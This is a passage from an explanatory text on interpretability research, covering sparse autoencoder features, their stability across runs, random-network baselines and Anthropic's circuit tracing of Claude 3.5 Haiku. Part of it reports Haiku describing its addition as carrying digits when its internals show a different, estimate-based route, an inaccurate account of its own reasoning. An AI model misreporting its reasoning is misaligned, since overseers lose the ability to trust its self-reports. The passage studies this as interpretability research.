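Evidence for one of these claims is not enough to establish the next. For example, a change that works on average may fail on a particular prompt. Rerunning that prompt with altered activations shows only the effects of the changes tested.

Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Ben's account of the XOR network was likewise indistinguishable from Anna's until someone replaced an activation. Before that, a careful researcher could have said what each neuron responds to, since Anna and Ben agreed on that, but not how the network combines these responses.

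## Features found by sparse autoencoders: whether the named parts are real

Anna and Ben agreed about the parts of their network because it had only two neurons, but each layer of a language model produces thousands of numbers for every piece of text. Researchers have mostly used sparse autoencoders to get parts with readable names. They can use accounts built from these parts to predict and change what a model does. This success doesn't settle whether the parts exist, since the ether theory also made good predictions even though the ether doesn't exist.

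### How an autoencoder builds its dictionary

A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild the activations at one chosen point in a network from a dictionary of directions:

activation ≈ f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + … + fₘ × dₘ + b

Each d is the direction of one dictionary item, a fixed list of numbers the same length as the activation. Each f is zero or positive and gives that item's strength on the current input, and b is a fixed list that the autoencoder always adds. The *encoder* half of the autoencoder calculates the strengths from the activation, and the *decoder* half adds up the directions.

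Training adjusts both halves to make this total small:

squared reconstruction error + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The second term is the *sparsity penalty*. A larger λ leaves fewer items active but makes the reconstruction worse. A newer design called TopK has no penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 items for GPT-2 Small, an early language model whose activations are 768 numbers long. On average, only 35 to 44 items were active at once.

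A dictionary can have more items than the activation has numbers. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the network uses them to represent three properties. French text has the direction (1, 0), computer code has (−0.5, 0.87) and sport has (−0.5, −0.87), so the directions are 120 degrees apart. A piece of code has the activation (−1, 1.73), which is twice the code direction.

Different sets of strengths can reconstruct the same activation. Strengths of 0, 2 and 0 for French, code and sport give the right activation, but so do 1, 3 and 1, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. The first set adds up to 2 and the second to 5, so the first has the lower penalty. An encoder can compute the first set by taking the dot product of the activation with each direction, which gives −1, 2 and −1, and replacing the negative results with zero.

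This fails when two properties occur together. If a text is both French and code, each with a strength of 2, the activation is (1, 1.73). The same encoder gives strengths of 1, 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is half the size it should be. So a network can pack features this tightly only if they rarely occur together. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, real networks pack features this way.

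A fourth item with the direction (0.5, 0.87) would solve the problem, because twice that direction is (1, 1.73), and it would reduce the sum of the strengths from 4 to 2. Training therefore favours an item for "French code", even though the network in this example has only French and code. Leask and colleagues make the same point with coloured shapes. Six items are enough for three colours and three shapes, but a larger dictionary can have nine items, one for each combination, and use one item per picture instead of two.

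The items in a trained dictionary are numbered but not named. To label an item, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. Because there are tens of thousands of items, they usually have a language model do this. They then test the label by having a model use it to predict which other texts will activate the item. A good score shows that the label describes what activates the item, but not how the network uses the item.

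Calling an item a feature of the model usually implies more than that. Anthropic described features as building blocks "that the model uses in its computations". Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would list the network's own basic units. Leask and colleagues call such a list *canonical* if it is unique, leaves nothing out, and contains no item made of smaller ones. An item could be missing from such a list and still be a real part. A sodium channel, for instance, has four similar sections, yet it passed all five of Craver's tests.

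### Do the same items turn up again?

The first of those tests requires a stable cluster of properties. At a minimum, a feature should reappear when someone repeats the search with a different dictionary.

Items often change as dictionaries grow. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic found an item for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three narrower items replaced it, including one for the letters and one for the digits. This is called *feature splitting*, and by itself it may mean only that the larger dictionary gives more detail.

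Leask and colleagues found that smaller dictionaries can miss information that larger ones capture. They added items from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. If the reconstruction improved, the smaller dictionary had been missing something, and if it got worse, the new item duplicated an old one. When they compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 items, 657 items in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". On texts that activated it, the smaller dictionary's error rose by twice as much as the larger one's.

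They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a 49,152-item dictionary, to see whether the items were made of simpler ones. The item for Albert Einstein split into scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words with a capital E. The item for rugby split into sport, words that start with R, and Ireland, among others. A language model given only the labels of the pieces picked the right original from five candidates 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But the pieces accounted for only 55 percent of the variation in the directions, so the Einstein item may well contain something the pieces don't capture.

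*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a different problem, *absorption*, using a dictionary with one item for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general item may not activate on "lion", because the specific item can also represent the L, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The general item's label would then have exceptions that nobody would guess, and a researcher who removed that item would leave in place the information that "lion" starts with L.

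In their main experiment, Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on the same network with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired up the items from the two runs and counted a pair as shared if the directions were within about 45 degrees of each other. That is close in a space of hundreds of dimensions, where two random directions are nearly always almost at right angles. For Pythia 160M, a small research model, the two runs shared 42 percent of their 32,768 items. For the much larger Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 items, they shared 30 percent.

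Adding more runs didn't help much. Even with nine, about 35 percent of the items in a typical run appeared in no other. Some of these items had good labels. For example, one run had an item for abbreviated names of places and institutions in legal citations, but the closest match in another run responded to punctuation marks. Earlier studies had found overlaps above 90 percent with smaller dictionaries and an older design, and Paulo and Belrose also got more overlap with that design. The amount of overlap therefore depends partly on choices about the autoencoder that have nothing to do with the language model.

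Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the best case for stability. They assume that activations are sums of a few directions from a fixed list, and prove that the list is then unique in a strong sense. Any shorter list that still describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many items at once. They compare such a list to the vocabulary of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree", which saves effort until the person wants to mention a tree on its own.

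The proof requires every combination of features to occur, in many different proportions. Coloured shapes don't meet this condition, because nothing is both a square and a circle, so the proof doesn't rule out the dictionary with nine combined items. We don't yet know how far real text meets the condition.

Their theory also predicts that a dictionary too small for the whole list will pick up the most common features first, and that larger dictionaries will keep them. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, mostly for use in search:

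- About 70 percent of the items in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 items.
- Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their items. Principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions, mostly shared none and never more than 15 percent.
- Some broad items disappeared as the dictionary grew, as feature splitting would suggest, and came back when it grew further.

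These results conflict less with Paulo and Belrose's than they first appear to. Paulo and Belrose found that the features common to all nine runs included the ones that fire most often, while the rarest features tended to appear in only one run. Large dictionaries contain many rare features, so their overlap across runs is low. However, quite a few frequent features also failed to reappear.

An experiment in which the true directions were known supports the same reading. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 directions. The most common was active in about one example in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Four autoencoder designs each reproduced 71 percent of the variation, normally a decent result, but three of them found only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, found 43 percent,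 nearly all of them among the most common. When every direction was equally common, TopK found 99.9 percent of them, while another design found 3 of the 3,200 and still reproduced about two thirds of the variation.

Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary's items are real. There is much stronger evidence for an item that is common and reappears across runs and dictionary sizes than for a rare item from a single run.

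### Finding a feature by another route

Craver also asks for detection by several independent methods, but researchers looking for features have less variety to draw on than Perrin did.

The main alternative to an autoencoder is a probe, which learns from examples that people have labelled. An autoencoder gets no labels, so if both find the same direction for French, that is some evidence that the direction is real. The evidence is weaker if almost any dictionary would have contained a suitable direction. Korznikov and colleagues tested this possibility by training autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, while keeping part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. In one version, the directions never changed. In another, the encoder's weights stayed fixed. In a third, which they call *soft-frozen*, each direction could turn by no more than about 37 degrees.

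A further test measured how well single items could identify properties such as the sentiment of a text. Normal dictionaries scored 0.72 and the restricted, half-random ones scored 0.69. An item's agreement with a probe is therefore weak evidence that the item is real, unless the agreement is much closer than a half-random dictionary would give.

Probes and autoencoders also share the assumption that features are directions. The networks that add modulo 113 represent numbers as positions on a circle, and Joshua Engels and others found a group of dictionary items in GPT-2 that traces out a circle for the days of the week. If the network uses the circle as a whole, separate items for Monday and Tuesday are divisions introduced by the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose suggest that different autoencoder runs may divide such shapes differently, which would explain some of the disagreement between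 runs.

Neurons are a more independent check, because nobody has to train anything to find them. If a dictionary item for legal citations matches a few neurons that respond to legal citations and add legal words to the output, two quite different methods give evidence of the same thing.

### Steering with half-random items

Steering with an item meets Craver's third criterion, at least in form, when it produces the expected change. But steering with a neuron's fixed list can also succeed, which was already a reason to be careful about this evidence. The restricted dictionaries are another reason. They scored 0.73 on a test of precise edits, which should change one piece of information in the model and leave the rest alone, and normal dictionaries scored 0.72.

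However, the soft-frozen control is looser than it sounds. Each activation vector in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two random directions of that length is typically about 0.02. An item that starts at right angles to a real feature and turns 37 degrees towards it ends up with a cosine of 0.6 to that feature. That is far from random, so a soft-frozen dictionary can learn quite a lot about the network. Even when the directions are fixed, the encoder still learns when to switch each item on. The scores show that the tests are too easy, but normal dictionaries may still have found something real.

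Steering is better evidence that a feature is real when its effect is selective. Tetrodotoxin was useful evidence for sodium channels because it blocked the sodium current and left the potassium current largely intact. Similarly, subtracting a feature for French from a model's activations should impair its French and little else, and should impair its French more than subtracting a random direction of the same size.

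### Ordinary runs and the part left over

The parts an explanation names should also exist under the conditions it explains. A dictionary is meant to explain the network's normal runs on normal text, but its reconstruction never exactly matches the activations in those runs. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, normal dictionaries reproduced about 85 percent of the variation in the activations.

Leask and colleagues measured how much this matters by replacing the activation with the reconstruction and running the rest of GPT-2. They scored the result on a scale where 0 percent is the damage from replacing the activation with zeros and 100 percent is no damage. The smallest dictionary scored 91.5 percent and the largest scored 98 percent.

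This scale makes a reconstruction look better than it is, because replacing the activation with zeros raises the loss so much. Suppose the normal loss is 3 and zeros raise it to 10. A score of 98 percent then means a loss of 3.14, so the model gives the right next word about 13 percent less probability than it would with the original activation. The part of the activation missing from the reconstruction therefore affects the network's predictions, and no item in the dictionary describes it.

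Steering can produce an effect that appears only when a researcher pushes a feature far above any strength it reaches on real text. Such an effect may be an artifact of the steering, like a structure that biologists see only in damaged cells.

### Readable items in networks that learned nothing

The last criterion is relevance. A dictionary item could be real without having much to do with what the network learned.

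Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, replaced the weights with random numbers of similar size, and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. A language model labelled a sample of the autoencoders' items. They then tested whether a model given the label could identify which words in a text activated the item. In many cases, especially with the larger models, the labels scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The labels did little better than chance only in a control where every occurrence of a word got new random numbers.

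A random network can have readable parts because text already has a structure that suits a sparse dictionary, since any particular word is absent most of the time. Random layers can pass this structure on. Heap and colleagues show this with three features in two dimensions, as in the example of French, code and sport. On a graph, the activations lie along three arms, and they still do after a small random network has transformed them, with even fewer points in between. An item for "lion" in a random network may therefore correspond to something real, the trace of that word, but training didn't put it there.

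One difference was that features in the trained networks responded to a wider variety of words in later layers, as we would expect if later layers deal with more abstract properties. Features in the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few at every depth. So some features in trained networks probably reflect learning, but we can't identify which ones from the scores of their labels.

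*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) connects such results with a 2009 brain-imaging experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis appeared to show brain activity related to the task. It tested so many points in the brain, without correcting for the number of tests, that some were bound to look significant.

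A researcher who searches a large dictionary can mistake a chance match for a real feature. Suppose the researcher searches 98,304 items for one that tracks deception, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of fitting the researcher's examples by luck. On average, about ten will fit even if none has anything to do with deception.

Méloux and colleagues propose applying the same method to the trained network and to copies that have the same design but random weights, then comparing the results. If the trained network scores higher than all of 99 random copies, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 100. When they applied a test of this kind to probes, some findings disappeared and the others became considerably weaker.

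They call this "a very low bar", but whether a dictionary clears it depends on the score. Many dictionaries would fail if scored on the quality of their labels, while some would pass if scored on the variety of words that activate an item in a late layer. Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to decide in advance which questions an explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure errors. Researchers can then report the whole range of explanations that fit, much as a clinical trial reports a range for a drug's effect.

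### Neurons instead

Two researchers who open the same model find the same neurons, whatever random seed they use. Neurons also have a special role in the calculation, because in simple networks each one has its own cut-off at zero, which a direction across many neurons lacks. By Craver's criteria, neurons are safer candidates for real parts than dictionary items. The objection to them was that nobody could say what they did. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater had no idea what it was for.

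Cammarata now estimates that about 90 percent of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, a large open model, have one main function if you count positive and negative activations separately. About 7 percent more have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Many neurons that look like mixtures seem to have started with one pattern and extended to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

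Cammarata's image models are a more direct challenge to superposition. If networks pack unrelated features into the same neurons when they have too few, smaller networks should be harder to interpret. Cammarata trained improved versions of the old image model across a 300-fold range of sizes, and all were interpretable. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had several for particular kinds of car. But Cammarata calls the figures for language models preliminary, and those figures depend on what counts as one job.

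Shone and Dunlap addressed two further objections in the study that found the neuron for "John". One was that the meaning of a neuron's output might change from layer to layer. When they moved outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. The other was that facts are spread over many neurons. They are, since making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact. In the second part, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

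Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how far neuron descriptions can be trusted. They used a Qwen model made up of many small subnetworks, called experts, only a few of which process each piece of text. AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion pieces of text. This second result is more convincing because it tested the descriptions on new text.

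They also found that the network needs few of its neurons at a time. When they set the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported how many neurons 23 open models needed when the loss of each was allowed to rise by the same 2.9 percent. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each piece of text rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest.

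Even if every one of those 286,000 neurons is real and readable, a list of them is too long to be a usable account of how a model chose one word, as is a printout of every multiplication. Someone still has to group the neurons, and the grouping can go wrong in the same ways that dictionaries do. Arora and colleagues partly address this by tracing which neurons matter for a particular output, which needs a far shorter list than the whole calculation.

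### Pieces of the weights

Some researchers divide up the weights instead of the activations, looking for pieces that add up to the network's weights, with only a few needed for any one input. The absolute-value network splits easily into two pieces, one with the connections of the neuron that handles positive numbers and one with those of the neuron that handles negative numbers. When the input is 3, removing the second piece doesn't change the output.

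Weights are attractive candidates for a network's real parts because they do the computing and stay the same across inputs, whereas a feature describes only a state that the computing passes through. But many different sets of pieces can add up to the same weights. To choose among them, the researcher has to add a preference for few or simple pieces, just as an autoencoder needs its sparsity penalty, and then show that the pieces aren't a product of that preference.

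### If features are only summaries

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a list of the features the network truly uses. Leask and colleagues advise trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Their view may be too pessimistic for some items, since many common ones reappear in Peng and colleagues' dictionaries. But few researchers have run all of these checks on a particular item before using it, so treating it as a summary is the sensible default.

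A summary can still be useful, as FitzHugh's simplified model of a neuron was. A feature for legal citations can help a researcher find the documents that a model treats as legal, whether or not the feature is one of the model's basic units. A feature can also be useful if it lets an engineer make a model flatter users less, provided the engineer checks that nothing else changes.

Other uses need more than a summary. In 2023, Chris Olah of Anthropic hoped that researchers might list all of a model's features and so check, for instance, that it will never lie. That check requires a complete list, but current dictionaries tend to miss rare features, and a second run finds many features that the first did not. Failing to find a feature for lying is therefore very weak evidence that the model won't lie. Finding one is more informative. If removing it stops a model from giving a particular false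 answer, and removing random directions doesn't, the researcher has found a cause of that answer, even if another autoencoder splits the feature into three.

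## Tracing steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku through a substitute network

A dictionary of features lists parts, but explaining an output also means showing how the parts act on each other. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to do this for a language model, using larger parts. It studied how GPT-2 Small finishes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In 99.3 percent of such sentences, the model prefers the right name, here "Mary", over the other. The paper explains this with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. *Duplicate token heads* detect that "John" occurs twice. *S-inhibition heads* use that signal to turn attention away from "John". *Name mover heads* then copy the name they attend to, now mostly "Mary", into the output.

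To test the account, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of the heads outside the circuit with averages from sentences that contain three unrelated names. The full model's score for "Mary" normally exceeds its score for "John" by 3.56, and the circuit alone kept 87 percent of that lead. They also predicted from the account that mentioning Mary a second time would confuse the model, and doing so raised the share of wrong names from 0.7 to 23 percent. But when they disabled all the name movers, the lead fell by only 5 percent, because backup heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, but still found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

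The figure of 87 percent depended on the details of the test. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) got scores from below 0 to above 100 percent for the same circuit by changing what they removed and what they put in its place. Averaging the percentages for each sentence can also give a different score from comparing total leads. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's lead is 2 on both. The circuit keeps 50 percent of the lead on the first and 200 percent on the second, an average of 125 percent. But its total lead is 4, which is 80 percent of the full model's 5.

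Some of these choices change what is being explained. Replacing a head's activation with an average preserves whatever all the sentences have in common, such as that a name should come next, while replacing it with zeros destroys that too. A circuit that passes the test with averages explains which name the model picks. To pass the test with zeros, a circuit must also explain why the model picks a name at all.

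### From a prompt to a graph

Attention heads are coarse parts, because one head can do different jobs in different texts. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that uses features instead. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

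The model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention layers move information from one token's position to another, and its layers of neurons process the information at each position. The method has five steps:

- The researchers train a *cross-layer transcoder* to do the neurons' work. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from itself, but a transcoder takes what enters a layer of neurons and predicts what comes out. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token. Putting it in place of the neurons gives the *replacement model*.
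- They run the original model on one prompt, record how much each head attends to each token, and treat those amounts as fixed. They also fix the factors by which the model rescales its activations.
- Wherever the features' output differs from that of the real neurons, they add the difference back as an *error node*.
- They draw an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likely next tokens, and each arrow shows how much one node directly adds to another.
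- They prune the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about 80 percent of the behaviour explained. Then they group features with similar roles by hand.

Because attention is fixed, the input to each feature is a sum. Suppose a feature that makes the model say "Austin" receives input from three nodes. A "Texas" feature has a strength of 3 and a connection weight of 0.8, so it adds 2.4. A "say a capital" feature has a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.5, so it adds 1. An error node adds 0.6. The total is 4, and the feature becomes active if that is above its threshold. The "Texas" feature supplies 60 percent of the input and the error node 15 percent. No arrows lead into an error node, so nobody can trace that 15 percent further back.

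With the errors added, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the graph is right, because even a transcoder with no features would match if the error nodes supplied everything. An attribution graph is a how-possibly model until someone tests it on the original model.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out the state first, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences.

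Lindsey and colleagues' graph shows two routes from Dallas to the answer, "Austin". In the longer route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model say a capital. Together with the Texas features, these activate "say Austin", which raises the score of "Austin". The more direct route does not go through Texas.

The researchers then changed features in the original model. In most tests they gave a group of features a negative strength, which suppresses the group more than setting it to zero would. Turning down the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, so the model named other state capitals. Turning down "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left Texas largely unaffected. Turning down "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals.

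In the most informative test, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the features that stood for California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, turned down the Texas features and turned up the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't produce that answer, so the model must be able to get from a state to its capital, and the state features must be able to control which capital it names. The swap doesn't show how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much came through the memorised link.

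Arora and colleagues also found evidence for such a step without using a substitute network. They traced circuits through a model's own neurons on questions of the same kind and found small sets of neurons that map a city to its state. Steering these neurons changed the model's answers. They studied a different model, so the result doesn't confirm the Haiku graph, but it makes it less likely that the state step is an artifact of transcoders.

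### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph splits into parallel paths. In the path for rough size, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". In the path for the last digit, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Only 95 ends in 5 and is close to 92, and Haiku answers 95.

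The feature for 6 + 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues show why the network needs such entries. A feature adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. A feature that detected every pair adding up to 5 would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 reuse the same four inputs, so their combined total is the same as that of the first two pairs. At least one of them must therefore also exceed the threshold, which would make the feature active for a sum of 4 or 6. The network therefore has to detect particular combinations first and collect them afterwards.

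Addition also let the researchers check their labels by plotting each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they relied on ordinary text alone, they made many mistakes, such as taking the feature for 6 + 9 to be a feature for any sum that ends in 5.

Interventions on the original model mostly agreed with the graph. Turning down the features for the last digit 6 weakened the last-digit path but left the rough-size path mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, turning down the features for the last digit 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

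The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in texts that contain no addition problem. In one list of references, the next token was the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was 1995, or 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. This result is better evidence than another sum would have been, because the text contains no instruction to add.

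### The method Haiku described

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. This school method gives the right answer to every such sum, so as an account of the network it is behaviourally faithful, but it gets the steps wrong. It is partly right about the last digit, since the network does have an entry for 6 + 9, but the graph shows a rough estimate of the whole sum instead of a carried 1. The researchers traced the 95 in this conversation too and found the same features as before.

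The digit experiments alone can't rule out carrying. The sums 6 + 9, 9 + 9 and 6 + 6 all leave a 1 to carry, so the school method also predicts an answer in the nineties each time. Replacing the last digits with 1 and 2 would be a better test, because the school method would then give 83, while the traced account predicts 93, the number ending in 3 that is closest to the estimate of 92. The best evidence against carrying is that estimate, which isn't part of the school method. Turning down the rough-size features weakened the features for the final sum but didn't affect the last-digit path.

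Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through whatever changes to its weights improve its predictions, and nothing forces the two to agree. A person who trusted the reply would expect the model to make a schoolchild's mistakes, such as forgetting to carry. The graph suggests different mistakes, such as an estimate far enough off to make the tens digit wrong.

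Other such reports may be accurate even though this one was wrong. In October 2025 Anthropic published evidence that models can sometimes introspect on their internal states. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes a small set of representations that Claude can report on and reason with, and a much larger amount of automatic processing underneath. Claude may well do small sums automatically. If so, a model's account of its reasoning could be accurate about some steps and invented for others, and someone would have to examine the model's internal processing to find out which.

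### How closely the substitute follows the original

Without the error nodes or the fixed attention, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on at best 50 percent of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues used only those on which the original predicted the correct token with less than 80 percent confidence. The figure is for a small research model with 18 layers, not Haiku. The Haiku substitute may well do worse, because the transcoder's reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent for the research model and 21.7 percent for Haiku.

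Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The *completeness score* is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and tokens instead of errors, with influential nodes counting for more. The *replacement score* is stricter because it counts only influence that can be followed from the prompt to the output. For one prompt on the research model, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, they were 0.78 and 0.37.

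The replacement scores differ so much because losses multiply along a path. If 20 percent of the input is error at each of two steps, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the influence is traceable. If 22 percent is error at each of four steps, 0.78⁴ = 37 percent is. Cross-layer features shorten the paths, from an average of 3.7 steps to 2.3 in another example. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a completeness score of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617 over 100 prompts, using a newer way of deciding how many features may be active in each layer. These figures are for a different model, so they don't measure progress since 2025. But they show that a large share of the influence can still pass through errors when about 90 percent of the input is accounted for.

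Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They drew the published cases from that quarter and call them a biased sample. The Dallas and 36 + 59 examples therefore show that the method can work, but they don't show how Haiku usually answers questions.

### What the interventions can confirm

Some of the interventions were almost certain to succeed. When the researchers change a feature, they hold the outputs of the neuron layers at values calculated in advance, up to a chosen layer. Within that range, the feature's direct effect on another feature follows from the same arithmetic that produced the arrow between them. This may partly explain why the Texas feature weakened when the researchers turned down the Dallas feature. The change from Austin to Sacramento is much better evidence, because it depends on what the original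 model did in the layers after the chosen one.

Ameisen and colleagues also checked the arrows on 20 prompts by removing each feature in turn and comparing its effect on later features with the influence the graph assigned to that feature. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ordered all the effects correctly. They then made the same change in the substitute and the original. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so a short stretch of a graph is more trustworthy than a long one.

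Some interventions also had selective effects, including one on a rhyming poem. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. Steering against them and towards "green" changed the last word only when the researchers did it at the line break. In 25 other poems, adding features for a chosen word made the model end the line with that word 70 percent of the time.

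Other results fit the graphs less well. The graphs suggested that features for unfamiliar names help make Haiku decline to answer, but turning them on didn't make it decline a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan. Many interventions also worked only at unnatural strengths. To make the model give a synonym of "small" instead of an antonym, the researchers set the synonym features to six times their strength on an ordinary prompt. They take the need for such strengths as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

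### Which gaps break the chain

Some of what a graph leaves out only makes the account coarser. Three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but for an acronym only the word's first letter matters, so treating them as one feature loses little detail. Grouping features is sometimes unavoidable. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them.

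Cross-layer features can cause a more serious error. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, separate transcoders for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them, which is harmless if the later ones only repeat the first. But some of the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, which then strengthened Copenhagen features in later layers. If the original model does this, the merged graph omits a real interaction between the two, so its arrows misrepresent the causal steps as well as simplifying them.

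In the Dallas graph, error nodes make the amounts uncertain without hiding the step through Texas. They did hide steps in another case, where Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software that was disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could see that refusal features were active but not what had activated them.

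Inactive features can also break the chain of steps, because the graph shows only active ones. By default, Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active when a user asks it a question. They stay active for a question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, but features for known people suppress them when the question is about Michael Jordan. Haiku therefore outputs "basketball" partly because the "can't answer" features are off, which the graph for that prompt doesn't show. The researchers found this only by comparing the two prompts.

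The most serious gap came from holding attention fixed. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The 2025 graph has a correct arrow from the first "Sally" to the answer, but the arrow explains almost nothing because it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the "B" in the list of options. In these cases, "attends to" is a filler term for the most important step.

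The Dallas graph has the same gap, which is that it doesn't explain why any head moved information from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence. The gap matters less there because the claim that the model represents the state as a step between the city and the capital doesn't depend on that explanation. So whether a gap makes an account fail or only makes it less detailed depends on what is being explained as well as on the graph.

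### Opening up attention

In July 2025 Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of the missing step. Before a head divides its attention, it gives each earlier token a score. The score multiplies a list of numbers from the token that is looking back, the *query*, by a list from the token it might look at, the *key*. If each list is a sum of features, the multiplication expands as in school algebra:

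(q₁ + q₂) × (k₁ + k₂) = q₁k₁ + q₁k₂ + q₂k₁ + q₂k₂

Each term belongs to one pair of features, so a researcher can see which pairs raised the score. With "Aunt Mary Sue" in place of "Aunt Sally", one important pair matched "Mary" with "the token after Mary". Another matched features for the names of aunts and uncles on both sides. Pairs that mixed these two kinds of features contributed little.

The account of "Sally" now includes the missing step. Early heads copy information from the first "Aunt" to the token "Sally", which gives "Sally" a feature for being an aunt's or uncle's name. When the model reaches the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, especially those with that feature. Kamath and colleagues reduced the feature only where these heads calculate their attention scores, and the model produced common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". They had to do this in 3 to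 10 percent of all heads to get the effect. They suspect that other heads compensate when only a few stop attending, much as the backup heads did in GPT-2.

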